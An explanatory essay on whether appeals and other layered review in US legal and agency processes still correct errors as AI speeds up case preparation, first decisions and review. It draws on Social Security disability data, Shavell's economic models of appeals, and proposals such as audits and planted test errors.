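# Whether layered human review still catches errors when AI speeds up decisions

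## How layered legal review works and what AI speeds up

In layered review, one or more further bodies re-examine a legal decision before it becomes permanent. Courts do this through appeals. Agencies that decide on benefits, taxes or immigration usually have their own internal review before a case can go to court. The reasoning is that whoever decides first handles many cases, often with incomplete information, and will get some wrong, so others with more time or a wider view should have a chance to correct the mistakes.

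AI can shorten some steps of the review process and leave others as slow as before. An agency that decides twice as fast also sends disputes to its reviewers twice as fast, and unless the reviewers work more hours, either a queue builds up or each case gets less attention. Whether errors go uncaught as a result depends on how the stages work together, which is easiest to see by following a single disputed claim.

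### One disability claim, stage by stage

Suppose a warehouse worker in the United States injures her back and applies for disability benefits from the Social Security Administration. An examiner in a state office, working under federal rules, overlooks a scan in her medical file and denies her claim. This denial is a first-stage decision, the original ruling by an official, a judge or an automated system before any review. Initial claims took 194.7 days on average between October 2025 and April 2026, according to the Social Security Administration. The agency's *Annual Data for Disability Reconsideration Average Processing Time (excludes technical denials)* explains that staff check a sample of initial claims before the decisions become final, so they may catch a few errors without any complaint. If her claim is not in that sample, no one reviews the denial unless she appeals.

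She has 60 days to ask for a reconsideration, according to AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans. A different examiner and medical team then review all the original evidence and anything she adds, without meeting her. They usually deny the claim again. The Empire Justice Center, a New York legal-services organisation, cites agency data showing that claimants win 16% of the time at this stage. It also cites an average delay of eight months. That figure comes from an association of claimants' representatives that supports a 2026 bill to make reconsideration optional.

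Next she can request a hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency official who decides cases individually. This is the first time she speaks to someone deciding her claim. The judge takes testimony, accepts new medical evidence and reconsiders the whole claim without deferring to the earlier denials, which lawyers call de novo review. Hearings took 266 days on average in the same seven months, and the Empire Justice Center says about half of claimants succeed.

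If she loses again, she has another 60 days to appeal to the Appeals Council, the agency's top review body. The Council reviews cases on paper, according to *SSI Appeals*, a guide from the Minnesota legal-aid site LawHelpMN. It can decline to review the case, which leaves the judge's decision in place, issue its own decision, or remand the case to an earlier stage to be decided again. Unusually, it can also take up a judge's decision on its own motion within 60 days, without an appeal from her (Social Security Administration, 2023). In June 2026 the Council had 42,380 cases pending and closed 8,070, according to the *Social Security Hearing System Dashboard* from Chronicle Legal, a commercial site that republishes agency data. At that rate, the queue is a little over five months' work.

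She can sue in a federal district court only at this point, again within 60 days. The court reads the record the agency compiled, without hearing new witnesses, and decides whether substantial evidence supports the agency's decision. It may then affirm, remand, or order the agency to pay. Chronicle Legal's *Federal Court Case Statistics* describes orders to pay as relatively rare. Such an order is one form of reversal, a reviewing body's decision to undo all or part of an earlier one.

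The averages add up to roughly two years and four months before the case reaches a judge outside the agency, not counting the time the worker takes to file each appeal. The sum is crude because the figures come from different sources and many claimants drop out along the way, but it does show that the first-stage decision accounts for less than a quarter of the time.

### What a reviewer may disturb

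A reviewer who disagrees with a decision cannot always change it. The standard of review determines how much the reviewer must defer to the earlier decision-maker, and in American law it varies with the kind of question under review.

| Standard | What it usually governs | When the reviewer steps in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| De novo | Questions of law | Whenever the reviewer would answer differently |
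| Clear error | Facts found by a trial judge | When the evidence leaves the reviewer firmly convinced of a mistake |
| Substantial evidence | Facts found by an agency after a hearing | When no reasonable person could have reached the finding on that record |
| Abuse of discretion | Judgement calls, such as whether to extend a deadline | When the choice falls outside the reasonable range or rests on a legal mistake |

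Whether the overlooked scan proves that the worker can no longer lift boxes is a question of fact. A court must leave the agency's answer in place if enough evidence supports it, even if the court would have weighed the scan differently. But the court decides for itself whether the rules required the administrative law judge to discuss the scan, because that is a question of law. Lawyers therefore work hard to present factual complaints as legal ones.

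Under the doctrine of harmless error, a reviewing court leaves a decision in place if a proven mistake did not affect the result. If the worker's other records would have defeated her claim whatever the scan showed, the court can acknowledge the oversight and still affirm. An affirmed decision has therefore passed only the particular test the court applied, which is sometimes a weak one.

Two further rules govern timing, and the first is finality. Federal courts of appeals must hear appeals from trial courts' final decisions, which are normally orders that resolve the entire case (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Court of Appeals*, 2026). There are exceptions for orders granting or refusing injunctions, and for a disputed question of law that the trial judge certifies as worth settling early. Otherwise, a party who gets a bad ruling in the first month must wait until the case ends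 to appeal it. The rule prevents piecemeal appeals but leaves some errors uncorrected in the meantime.

The other is the stay, an order that stops a decision from taking effect while a court reviews it. Filing an appeal does not generally suspend a ruling, so the losing party has to ask for a stay. Federal courts consider how likely the appeal is to succeed, whether the applicant would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, how a stay would affect the other side, and whether it would serve the public interest. A stay is useless to the injured worker because a denial leaves nothing to suspend, and she goes without the money until someone reverses it. For a person facing deportation or the owner of a building facing demolition, an appeal may be pointless without a stay.

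The upper layers also decide relatively few cases. The Congressional Research Service counts 24,318 cases decided on the merits by the 12 regional courts of appeals in fiscal year 2025. The Supreme Court received 3,856 filings in its 2024 term and decided 68 argued cases. It picks cases largely to settle disagreements between lower courts, so the court of appeals is the last court to review an ordinary error in an ordinary litigant's case.

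### What the system takes for granted

Layered review depends on errors lasting long enough, and staying visible enough, for a later reviewer to find them, though the rules rarely state this assumption.

For review to correct an error, somebody must still be able to undo the decision when the reviewer gets to it. The correction window is the time between a decision and the point at which its effects become irreversible. The injured worker's window is long for money, since the agency can pay her arrears years later, but short for housing, since arrears do not give back a home she lost in the meantime. A claimant who misses a deadline without good cause can also lose the right to go further, and governments can shorten the deadlines, as the 2026 immigration appeals rule set out to do.

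Visibility is the harder condition to meet. At nearly every stage above, review begins only if the claimant complains, so she has to suspect that something went wrong. The error must also leave a trace in the record. An overlooked scan leaves one because it is in the file and the denial letter doesn't mention it. But if software summarised the file and left out the scan, and every later reviewer worked from that summary, four people could examine the claim and all miss the scan. Adding layers of review doesn't catch a shared error like this, which several stages miss because they rely on the same source, tool or habit.

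Speed alone does not violate either condition. If the state office had denied the claim a month sooner, the worker would have reached every later stage a month sooner and lost nothing. Problems arise when decisions take effect before anyone can challenge them, or when reviewers keep pace by reading less. The effect of AI therefore depends on whether it speeds up case preparation, the first-stage decision, or the review.

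### Faster preparation, same court calendar

The gains in speed are easiest to observe in preparation. For *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases*, Karp (2026) interviewed American litigators in July. One, Sharon Caffrey of Duane Morris, described using AI to find conflicts among a thousand documents early in a case, a job that would take a paralegal or junior lawyer several weeks. AI also speeds up drafting and legal research, though lawyers then spend some of the saved time checking the output for invented cases.

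Most of the lawyers Karp spoke to said that cases have not sped up. "Cases continue to move on the schedule the court sets," said Adam Shartzer of Fish & Richardson. Procedural rules fix many of the intervals, and the rest depend on judges' calendars, disputes over evidence and the availability of witnesses. These are practitioners' impressions rather than measurements of case length, but the explanation is persuasive because writing a brief in an afternoon instead of a week doesn't shorten any of those intervals.

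Faster preparation may even slow the courts down, because AI makes it easier to file and keep filing while the number of judges stays the same. Karp cites an April 2026 paper in which Anand Shah and Joshua Levy found that people without lawyers brought 16.8% of federal court filings in fiscal year 2025, up from an earlier average of 11%. The number of docket entries in these cases' first 180 days rose 158% above the pre-AI level.

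### Faster first decisions

The clearest official numbers come from Social Security. Its average processing time for an initial disability claim fell 15% in two years, from 229.5 days to 194.7, while its full-time permanent staff also shrank by 15%. Processing times for veterans' disability claims have fallen too.

It is unclear how much of this is due to AI, because nobody has published a breakdown separating the software's contribution from changes in management or workload. The agency credited recent process upgrades, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). One of its AI tools, IMAGEN, helps examiners find the relevant passages in long medical records, and the federal Technology Modernization Fund is paying to improve it. The fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* lists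 shorter processing times as an expected result of the project.

Private arbitration has gone further, at least in its announced plans. In arbitration, the parties agree to let a neutral person outside the courts settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association, one of the main American providers, announced in September 2025 that it would offer an AI arbitrator from that November for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Developers trained the system on the reasoning in past construction cases, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). Both sides must agree to use it.

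The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a process in which the parties submit their arguments and evidence, an AI system summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries. The system then analyses the key issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises where needed and issues. The parties never see the analysis or the draft, so they can catch mistakes in the summaries, but only the arbitrator can catch bad reasoning based on an accurate summary. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators may end up checking a machine's output instead of deciding cases, and checkers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept such output without enough scrutiny.

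The association claims that the tool resolves cases 20–25% faster and cuts costs by 35–45%. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association also said case time could fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, a cut of 40–50%. Neither estimate of time saved deserves much weight yet, because neither came from finished disputes. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI arbitrator had not issued its first award as of March 2026, and the law firm Akin's *International Arbitration* attributes the 20–25% figure to trials of the tool. The savings are still plausible, since the process consists entirely of reading and writing.

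The design matters more than the percentage because arbitration has so few later layers of review. The injured worker has four chances to get the decision corrected after her first denial, while a company that accepts an AI-drafted award relies mostly on the arbitrator's read-through. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg that courts can set aside an award if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, misbehaved or showed bias, but generally cannot examine the reasoning. He doubted that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award. In an earlier case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the plaintiff accused a human arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute, and a federal court dismissed the challenge in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction.

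### Faster review

The best evidence on the reviewing side is a survey of American federal judges. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 answered in December 2025. Of the respondents, about 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had.

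The 60% figure may overstate how many judges use AI. Asked separately what they used AI for, 51% of judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen who had just reported using some tool. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30%. Two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, and the same number said they used it to make decisions. Use by law clerks was somewhat higher, as far as the judges knew. One judge described a clerk who, as an experiment, asked an AI tool for a memo and found that ten of the eleven cases it cited did not exist.

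Judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer the survey. Only six appeals judges replied, so it provides almost no evidence about the courts whose main job is to correct other courts. District judges, who hear challenges to Social Security denials, were better represented, and 46.5% of them had never used the tools. The answers are a year old, and use has probably grown since. Still, looking up precedents with AI once a month doesn't change how fast a judge decides cases.

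Agencies and foreign courts have moved faster. The Social Security Administration (2024) listed a tool called Insight, which reads the text of disability decisions and alerts adjudicators to possible quality problems before a case goes to the next reviewer or the claimant. This extra check might save time later by preventing remands. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) reports that Brazilian courts are building their own generative AI systems and that some Chinese courts use software to draft judgments. It also cites a claim that some courts cut case processing time by more than 50%, but that figure comes from IBM, which has an interest in the result.

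Some pipelines have therefore sped up substantially and others only slightly. At Social Security, the review stage sped up more than the first decision, the reverse of the expected order. Average hearing times fell by a quarter in two years, from 357 days to 266. Yet the agency's budget request projected that pending hearings would rise from about 281,000 to 349,000 by the end of September 2026, according to Allsup (2026), a company that represents claimants. One likely reason is that as state offices cleared their backlog of first decisions, part of it moved up to the judges.

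## The view that appeals still catch the errors that matter

A longer queue doesn't have to let more errors through if the right cases are in it, and there is a good argument that they tend to be. In most legal systems the losing party decides whether to start a review, and usually knows things about the case that no reviewer does. An injured worker, for example, knows that she had a scan and what her doctor told her about it. If people with good grounds appeal and most of the others give up, reviewers can spend their time on a small group of cases in which errors are common, however quickly the first decisions were made.

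Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, gave this argument its standard form in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). He asked why a society would pay for appeals when it could spend the money on better trials. He answered that better trials cost more in every case, while an appeals court hears only the cases that losers bring. The same reasoning explains why losers have the right to start a review and the higher court does not, since the court would have to study every case to learn what the losers already know.

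### Pricing out hopeless appeals

Losers sort themselves in this way only if appealing costs the right amount. A rational loser appeals when the expected gain is larger than the cost. Call the cost c, the expected gain from appealing a wrong decision Rc, and the expected gain from appealing a correct one Rn. Someone with a sound appeal files if Rc is greater than c, and someone with a hopeless appeal stays away if c is greater than Rn. Both happen when

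Rc > c > Rn

Shavell wrote the condition in this form in *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process"* (1996). It can hold even if the appeals court makes mistakes, as long as the court reverses wrong decisions more often than correct ones, because the cost can then fall between Rc and Rn.

In a dispute over $10,000, a sound appeal might have an 80% chance of success and a weak one 10%. The sound appeal is then worth $8,000 on average and the weak one $1,000, so if appealing costs more than $1,000 but less than $8,000, only the sound appeal is worth filing.

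| Cost of appealing | Average net gain, sound appeal | Average net gain, hopeless appeal | Who files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $9,000 | –$1,000 | –$8,000 | Nobody |
| $3,000 | $5,000 | –$2,000 | Only losers with sound appeals |
| $500 | $7,500 | $500 | Everybody |

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and AI drafting cuts the cost of an appeal from $3,000 to $500. At $3,000, only the 100 wrong decisions are appealed, and the court corrects 80 of them, leaving 20 wrong outcomes. At $500, all 1,000 decisions are appealed. The court still corrects 80 errors, but it also reverses 90 of the 900 correct decisions, so there are now 110 wrong outcomes, compared with 100 if nobody could appeal. This assumes that the court reads just as carefully with ten times the work.

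In the top row, a person who would have to pay $9,000 to recover $10,000 won't appeal, however obvious the mistake. If the cost falls to $3,000, the system works for her. Cheaper drafting therefore helps until the cost drops below the value of a hopeless appeal, and does harm after that.

### Fees, subsidies and the evidence so far

Shavell proposes a fee when appealing costs too little and a subsidy when it costs too much. In the example, any fee between $500 and $7,500 restores the screen when drafting costs $500, and any subsidy between $1,000 and $8,000 restores it when drafting costs $9,000. A court could misjudge the amount badly and still choose one that works, but the workable range depends on the stakes. For a $100,000 dispute with the same odds, the total cost of appealing must fall between $10,000 and $80,000, so no flat fee would work for both disputes.

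Shavell gave a further reason to charge more for appeals in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (2010). Appellants pay their own costs but not those of the court or the other side, so they appeal too often. In his example, a reversal is worth $250,000, and an appeal costs the appellant $40,000 and everyone else $60,000. The appellant will appeal if the chance of success is above 16%, but the appeal is worth its full cost only if the chance is above 40%. If AI cut the appellant's cost to $10,000, those thresholds would fall to 4% and 28%. The appeals added by cheaper drafting would each have a 4% to 16% chance of success, too low to justify their cost to the court and the other side.

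Correcting this would take a $60,000 fee, and Shavell acknowledged that large fees conflict with the idea that everyone should have access to an appeal. (The federal filing fee was $450 when he wrote.) A deposit that the court returns to winners would be less of a burden. If the deposit were $1,000, the appellant with a sound case in the $10,000 dispute would lose $200 of it on average and the one with a hopeless case $900, enough to make the hopeless appeal not worth filing even when drafting costs only $500. But a disability claimant with no income would still have to come up with the $1,000.

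The best evidence on whether AI is already weakening the screen against weak cases comes from new lawsuits, not appeals. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) scored federal complaints by people without lawyers for signs of AI drafting. The flagged complaints cited more law than the others, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest, and they were no more likely to win. This could be because easier drafting lets in weaker cases or because AI drafts spoil decent ones. Cohen-Sasson also had to infer from the text who had used AI.

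In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) compared self-represented suits from before and after capable chatbots arrived and found little change in quality, even though the number of suits and the paperwork in each one had grown. If hopeless cases made up most of the increase, average quality should have dropped, although self-represented plaintiffs already did so badly that there was little room for a fall. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* describes the findings as a possible sign that AI is helping people get to court without a lawyer, which would put these cases in the top row of the table.

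Cohen-Sasson's figures offer some support for this view. The self-represented share rose in most kinds of civil case after ChatGPT's release, but it fell by 2.31 percentage points in Social Security suits and by 3.73 in immigration suits. Social Security suits are mostly challenges to the agency's denials, so they are effectively appeals. The share likely fell because drafting is a small part of the burden of such an appeal. The injured worker spends more than two years inside the agency before she can file one, and a chatbot doesn't shorten the wait. The share could also have fallen because more claimants found lawyers.

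### How the threat of an appeal works

The possibility of an appeal can improve decisions even when nobody files one. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006), Shavell modelled an official who wants to decide wrongly, out of bias or private interest, and can foresee which decisions the parties will appeal.

Suppose the correct award is $50,000, the official would prefer to give $20,000, and an appeal costs each side $5,000. The claimant will appeal any award below $45,000, because the appeals court would raise it to $50,000. The official therefore awards $45,000, since a lower award would lead to the $50,000 award, which he likes even less. The claimant gets close to the correct amount without an appeal.

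Cheap appeals are beneficial in this model. If appealing cost $500, the official would have to award $49,500, and Shavell shows that the ideal subsidy covers the whole cost of an appeal. This result differs from the screening condition, under which a cost near zero lets everybody appeal, because the appeals court in the 2006 model never errs. A hopeless appeal is then worth nothing, so nobody files one even if it is free. Whether cheap AI drafting helps or hurts therefore depends heavily on how often reviewers reverse correct decisions. Shavell also finds that when officials misjudge who will appeal, some appeals occur, and a subsidy may cost more than it is worth.

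He compares appeals with random monitoring, in which a supervisor audits decisions picked by chance. Audits deter bad decisions only if the supervisor carries some out, since he doesn't know which decisions are bad before looking. An appeal is "monitoring from below by an informed party", and the threat of one may be enough to deter bad decisions. But audits can do better under some conditions. The threat of appeal lets the official stray from the correct decision by up to the cost of appealing, while a high enough expected penalty for bad decisions found by audit would lead him to make the correct one.

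Two of Shavell's extensions apply directly to disability claims. Only the claimant can appeal, so the threat of appeal discourages officials from being too strict but not from being too generous. The Appeals Council partly fills this gap because it can take up cases on its own motion. With several levels of appeal, the first decision can differ from what the top court wants by as much as the combined cost of all the levels. If four appeals cost $5,000 each, an error of up to $20,000 would not be worth anyone's while to correct.

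For the threat of an appeal to prevent errors, the decision-maker must also be able to respond to it. An official who expects an appeal may take more care over the next denial. Software will produce the same denial whether or not claimants can appeal, unless the people who run it notice the reversals and change it.

### Letting the court turn cases away

If too many people appeal, a court could look briefly at each case and hear only the promising ones. Lawyers call this discretionary review, and the US Supreme Court uses it to pick its cases. In the 2010 article, Shavell proposed offering it at the first level of appeal as an option alongside the full appeal. He found no existing legal system that offers this choice.

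He uses the same $250,000 reversal and $100,000 appeal, and adds a short look that costs $20,000. From the short look, the court learns whether the chance of reversal is 90% or only 10%. If an appellant starts with even odds, going straight to a full appeal gives society an average net benefit of $25,000. Taking a short look first raises that to $42,500, because half the time it avoids the $100,000 cost of a full appeal. If the starting chance is below 23%, it is best to drop the case. If it is above 69%, the short look is a waste because the court will almost certainly take the appeal anyway.

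Shavell put the number of American appeals that courts had to hear at roughly 220,000 a year, of which about three-quarters failed to win a reversal. If three-quarters of those appellants took the short look, he estimated, full appeals would fall to about 84,700. That estimate depends heavily on how many appellants would choose the short look, and AI makes his assumption less reliable. Appellants would choose it to avoid the expense of a full brief. Shavell noticed that people with free lawyers might not, since a full appeal costs them nothing extra. Free drafting by AI would put many more people in that position. He suggested giving appellants with free lawyers better representation if they went through the short look first, and a court could offer users of AI a similar incentive, such as a guaranteed oral hearing.

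Turning cases away also weakens the threat of appeal. In one of Shavell's 2006 examples, the correct decision is 10 on a numerical scale and the official would prefer 2. Under the threat of appeal, he chooses 8 when the court must hear every case, but only 6.54 when it can refuse those that aren't worth the cost.

### Why speed should make no difference

Shavell wrote before generative AI existed, but his argument extends to it fairly naturally because none of the three quantities in the screening condition is a length of time. An agency that decides more claims with the same error rate needs more reviewers, but it doesn't need a new method of review. A person who has lost something and wants it back still starts the review, and that person's motive is the same however long the denial took.

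A losing party is also well placed to find some AI errors. A lawyer whose client has lost can check whether the precedents cited in the ruling exist. In 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on an order with fabricated content. The tools that help an examiner search a thousand pages of medical records can also help a claimant find the page the examiner missed.

The argument is weakest when losers can't tell whether the decision was wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions with 100 errors, if none of the losers can tell, each has the same average chance of success, 17%, which makes an appeal worth $1,700. If appealing costs more than that, nobody files, and if it costs less, everybody does, so no fee can separate the wrong decisions from the right ones.

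People who lose a decision usually have some idea whether it was wrong. Shavell's 1995 article allows for imperfect information, and a claimant doesn't have to understand the software to see that a denial letter describes her injury wrongly. But a denial based on a score or summary she never sees gives her very little to go on. Evidence on who actually appeals is needed to judge how well the choice to appeal still separates wrong decisions from correct ones.

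### Schwartz's objection

Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, argued that the screen stops working once judges rely on it. If it worked perfectly, only people with sound appeals would file. A judge who understood this could infer from the existence of an appeal that the decision was wrong, and reverse it without opening the file. Losers with hopeless cases would then notice that every appeal succeeds. Their appeals would be worth the full $10,000 instead of $1,000, so they would file too, and the judge could no longer infer anything from the existence of an appeal. Schwartz doubted that a stable pattern would emerge.

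He added that sound and hopeless appeals cost about the same to bring, and that the state can't charge more for hopeless ones because it doesn't know which they are. The only difference he could think of was that a lawyer might charge more to argue a bad case, and he expected contingency fees, under which lawyers are paid only if they win, to eliminate it. AI would remove any difference that remained, since a chatbot writes a plausible argument for a bad case as quickly as for a good one.

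Shavell anticipated this problem in his 1995 article, which said that procedural rules should forbid judges to draw the inference. Schwartz replied that a rational judge would have no reason to obey such a rule once the appeal had been brought. Shavell answered in 1996 that real judges base their decisions on what happened at trial. He had asked teachers of civil procedure, who agreed that it would be unseemly for an appeals judge to give the fact of the appeal as a reason, and that doing so would perhaps itself be grounds for reversal.

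Shavell has the stronger argument, at least for courts that must explain their decisions. Judges could still privately infer error from an appeal, but about three-quarters of American appeals fail, so judges evidently don't treat an appeal as proof of error. The same figure is also a problem for Shavell, because it suggests that the screen let through many unsound appeals long before AI. With the odds in the worked example, a 25% success rate would mean that only about one in five appeals was sound.

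Schwartz also objected that Shavell let people choose whether to appeal but took the cases arriving at trial as given. If costs can screen appeals, they can screen lawsuits too, and a trial court that heard mostly deserving claims would leave fewer errors to correct. Shavell answered that such a court could still get the damages or the punishment wrong. This shows that appeals would keep some value, but not how much.

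### What appeals do to an honest judge

In Shavell's 2006 model, the prospect of an appeal discourages a wayward official from making improper decisions. Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, examines how it affects a trial judge who is unbiased and wants the same outcomes as the appeals court. She wants the final outcome to be correct, and she also dislikes being reversed. She can work harder to find out who should win, but she would rather avoid the effort. The losing party then decides how hard to search for a mistake, and a richer party searches harder.

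A judge who cares more about reaching the right outcome than about being reversed does less work than she would if nobody could appeal, because she counts on the loser to find her mistakes. In close cases she also leans towards the poorer party, because the richer one has the means to prove her wrong if she makes a mistake.

A judge who cares more about avoiding reversals works harder than she would without appeals, as Shavell would expect. But in close cases she favours the richer party, since the poorer one is less likely to expose a mistake. Hübert's illustrative figures imply that in an evenly balanced case, ruling against the richer party carries a 23% risk of reversal, compared with 12.5% for ruling against the poorer party. The model therefore predicts that appeals make a judge either lazier or biased towards the richer party, but not both, depending on how much she cares about avoiding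 reversals.

Earlier models by Charles Cameron and Lewis Kornhauser reached more favorable conclusions about appeals, and Hübert attributes the difference to their assumptions. One model assumed that judges didn't mind being reversed, and the other that the two sides were equally well informed. Neither assumption is realistic, so Hübert's objection has force. But it applies mainly to close cases, and Hübert's model doesn't show which kind of judge is more common.

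Cheap AI would affect Hübert's results in opposite ways. If it made the poorer party as good at finding mistakes as the richer one, the judge's lean would disappear, because she would face the same risk whichever way she ruled. But if it made losers in general better at finding mistakes, a judge who relies on them would do even less. An official who signs AI-drafted denials without checking them, reasoning that claimants can always appeal, is behaving like that judge, and this is harmless only if the claimants do appeal.

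Hübert also assumes that litigants can't make things up in their briefs, because the penalties are severe and detection is likely. Hübert concedes that briefs would be much less useful without this assumption. AI tools that invent precedents already weaken it. Reviewers can easily look up an invented case, but checking a confident misreading of a real medical record takes them as long as checking a correct reading.

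## The view that review must be redesigned for speed

An appeal corrects only one case, and only if the person who lost brings it. Suppose a benefits agency uses software to summarise medical files, the software drops every scan saved in a certain format, and 1,000 claimants are wrongly denied benefits as a result. If 150 of them appeal and all 150 win, the agency has corrected 15% of the errors and may still be running the faulty software. The law professors Daniel Ho and David Marcus and the former Social Security appeals judge Gerald Ray argue in *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) that when an agency errs "wholesale", "retail" appeals leave many of the errors undetected.

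Having AI do the checking may not help either, since a checker built on the same model could overlook the same scans. The alternative is for courts and agencies to design review deliberately, by setting its tempo (how quickly and how often someone reviews decisions, compared with how fast the agency makes them), its depth (how much time and checking each case gets) and the chances people have to get a mistake corrected.

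The idea long predates generative AI. In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, urged them to check the quality of their decisions statistically. It renewed the advice in December 2021, suggesting that agencies could review a random sample, a stratified sample, cases with particular features, or every case.

### Reviewing AI-assisted rulings afresh

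In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, the Louisiana appeals judge Scott Schlegel argues for reviewing every part of an AI-assisted ruling de novo, including findings of fact and rulings on evidence. Appeals courts normally defer on those questions because the trial judge watched the witnesses and managed the trial. Software did neither, and Schlegel asks "why would we ever give deference to a bot?" He adds that a judge can explain how she weighed the evidence while an AI system often can't, and that an appeals court can't inspect the training data for bias.

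The proposal addresses errors that survive because a reviewer has to defer to the decision that contains them. If Congress extended the proposal to agencies, a federal court could weigh the injured worker's overlooked scan for itself.

Schlegel accepts that appeals courts would have more work and that cases could slow down. The rule would also have to specify which uses of AI trigger it, since a judge who asks a chatbot for precedents and a judge who lets it draft her findings have both used AI. The appeals court would not learn of either use unless the judge disclosed it, and judges would have a reason not to, because their rulings would lose the deference they normally receive. The black-box argument is also weaker when the judge writes her own reasons, because the appeals court can test those in the usual way, whatever prompted them.

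De novo review doesn't help people who don't appeal, and it wouldn't catch a shared error, such as a summary that leaves out the scan.

A new standard of review could save time in some places. Hausman (2020), in *Reviewing Administrative Review*, concluded that Social Security's Appeals Council is too deferential on the facts, which it can't review as a whole, and not deferential enough on harmless errors, for which it must reverse decisions. If the Council could let harmless errors pass, its staff would have more time to review the facts.

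### Random audits

Random audits, the alternative to appeals that Shavell considered, can find errors that nobody appeals, including overpayments.

However, auditors spend most of their time on correct decisions. If an agency makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and auditors check 5%, they read 50 files, find about five errors and leave the other 95 in place. A small audit also gives an imprecise estimate of the error rate, since five errors in 50 files are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 22%. Ho, Marcus and Ray found that several agencies use peer review instead, with adjudicators commenting on each other's drafts.

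An audit is worthwhile mainly if the agency traces the errors to their causes. If three of the five errors involve missing scans, staff can repair the software and look for other claims it damaged. Social Security's appeals office has done roughly this, though it started from cases that courts had remanded rather than from a random sample. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that staff charted which mistakes led to remands and followed up with focused reviews of the problem areas. They found that nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Adjudicators had probably adopted shortcuts that usually, but not always, led to an acceptable result.

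### Planted test errors

An audit counts only the errors that the auditors notice. If they notice half, an agency with a 10% error rate will report 5%. To interpret the reported figure, the agency needs to know the auditors' catch rate, which is the share of errors in the reviewed cases that they notice.

A supervisor can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by slipping files with known mistakes into their queue and counting how many they spot. If they spot 30 out of 40, their catch rate on planted errors is 75%. If they also found 60 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 80 in total, assuming the real errors were no harder to spot than the planted ones.

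*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives an example from software security. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems searched for 63 synthetic vulnerabilities and found 54 (86%). They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software, but a catch rate can be calculated only for the synthetic ones because nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed.

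Ghanem would also use planted errors to detect shared error. Suppose an AI drafter makes a mistake in 10% of cases and a reviewer misses 20% of planted mistakes. If the reviewer is as good at spotting the drafter's mistakes as anyone else's, 2% of cases will go out wrong. Ghanem's test compares that prediction with what happens:

ρ = share of cases that go out wrong ÷ (drafter's error rate × reviewer's miss rate on planted errors)

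If 5% of cases go out wrong, ρ is 0.05 ÷ (0.10 × 0.20), or 2.5. A ρ of 1 would mean that the drafter and reviewer fail independently. Here the reviewer misses half of the drafter's mistakes but only a fifth of the planted ones, which suggests that the two share blind spots. Ghanem treats as untested the hypothesis that AI systems of the same family fail together when they write, defend and test software. The ratio is meant to help settle the question.

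Planting errors takes skilled staff away from real files, and the agency must make sure that no invented denial reaches a real person. A more serious limit is that whoever plants the error has to know the right answer. This is easy when the error is a missing scan or a wrong date of birth, but hard when it is a judgement about how much pain a claimant can work through, because two careful reviewers may disagree. Reviewers could therefore catch most planted errors and still review the hardest questions poorly.

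### Recording the reviewer's answer first

Ghanem points out that a person who reads the software's answer before forming a view is no longer an independent check. One remedy for this automation bias is to have the reviewer record a provisional answer before seeing the software's. When the two differ, the reviewer explains the final choice or a colleague reviews the case. The agency can then count how often reviewers dropped a correct answer after seeing a wrong one.

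Requiring reviewers to reach their own answer before they see the AI's uses up most of the time that AI was supposed to save. Under the American Arbitration Association's process, for example, the arbitrator would have to read the submissions and sketch an award before opening the AI's draft. An agency could lose less time by requiring this in only a sample of cases. The method also can't expose a mistake in a summary that AI prepared for the reviewer.

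Social Security went further in one project and hid a model's estimates from the people deciding claims, so as not to prejudice them. Its appeals office had built the model to estimate the chance that a pending claim would succeed, and staff generally moved claims likely to succeed up the queue. Glaze and colleagues report that the model marked 10% of cases as likely awards, when only 2.5–3% usually ended in a fully favourable decision. Because adjudicators didn't see the estimates, this error affected only the order of the queue. If they had seen them, they might have granted claims that they should have refused.

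The agency's Insight tool also checks work that a person has already done. Hearing staff run it on their own drafts, and it checks for about 30 kinds of problem without suggesting remedies. Software like this can check every draft rather than a sample, but it finds only the kinds of error its developers anticipated. Social Security's internal studies associate Insight with better work, but formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy and remands have been limited, according to Glaze and colleagues.

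### Matching depth to the stakes

A reviewer with 50 files and an eight-hour day can give each file just under ten minutes, or she can give ten of them 40 minutes each and the rest two minutes each. The second plan is better if those ten are the cases where a mistake would do the most damage.

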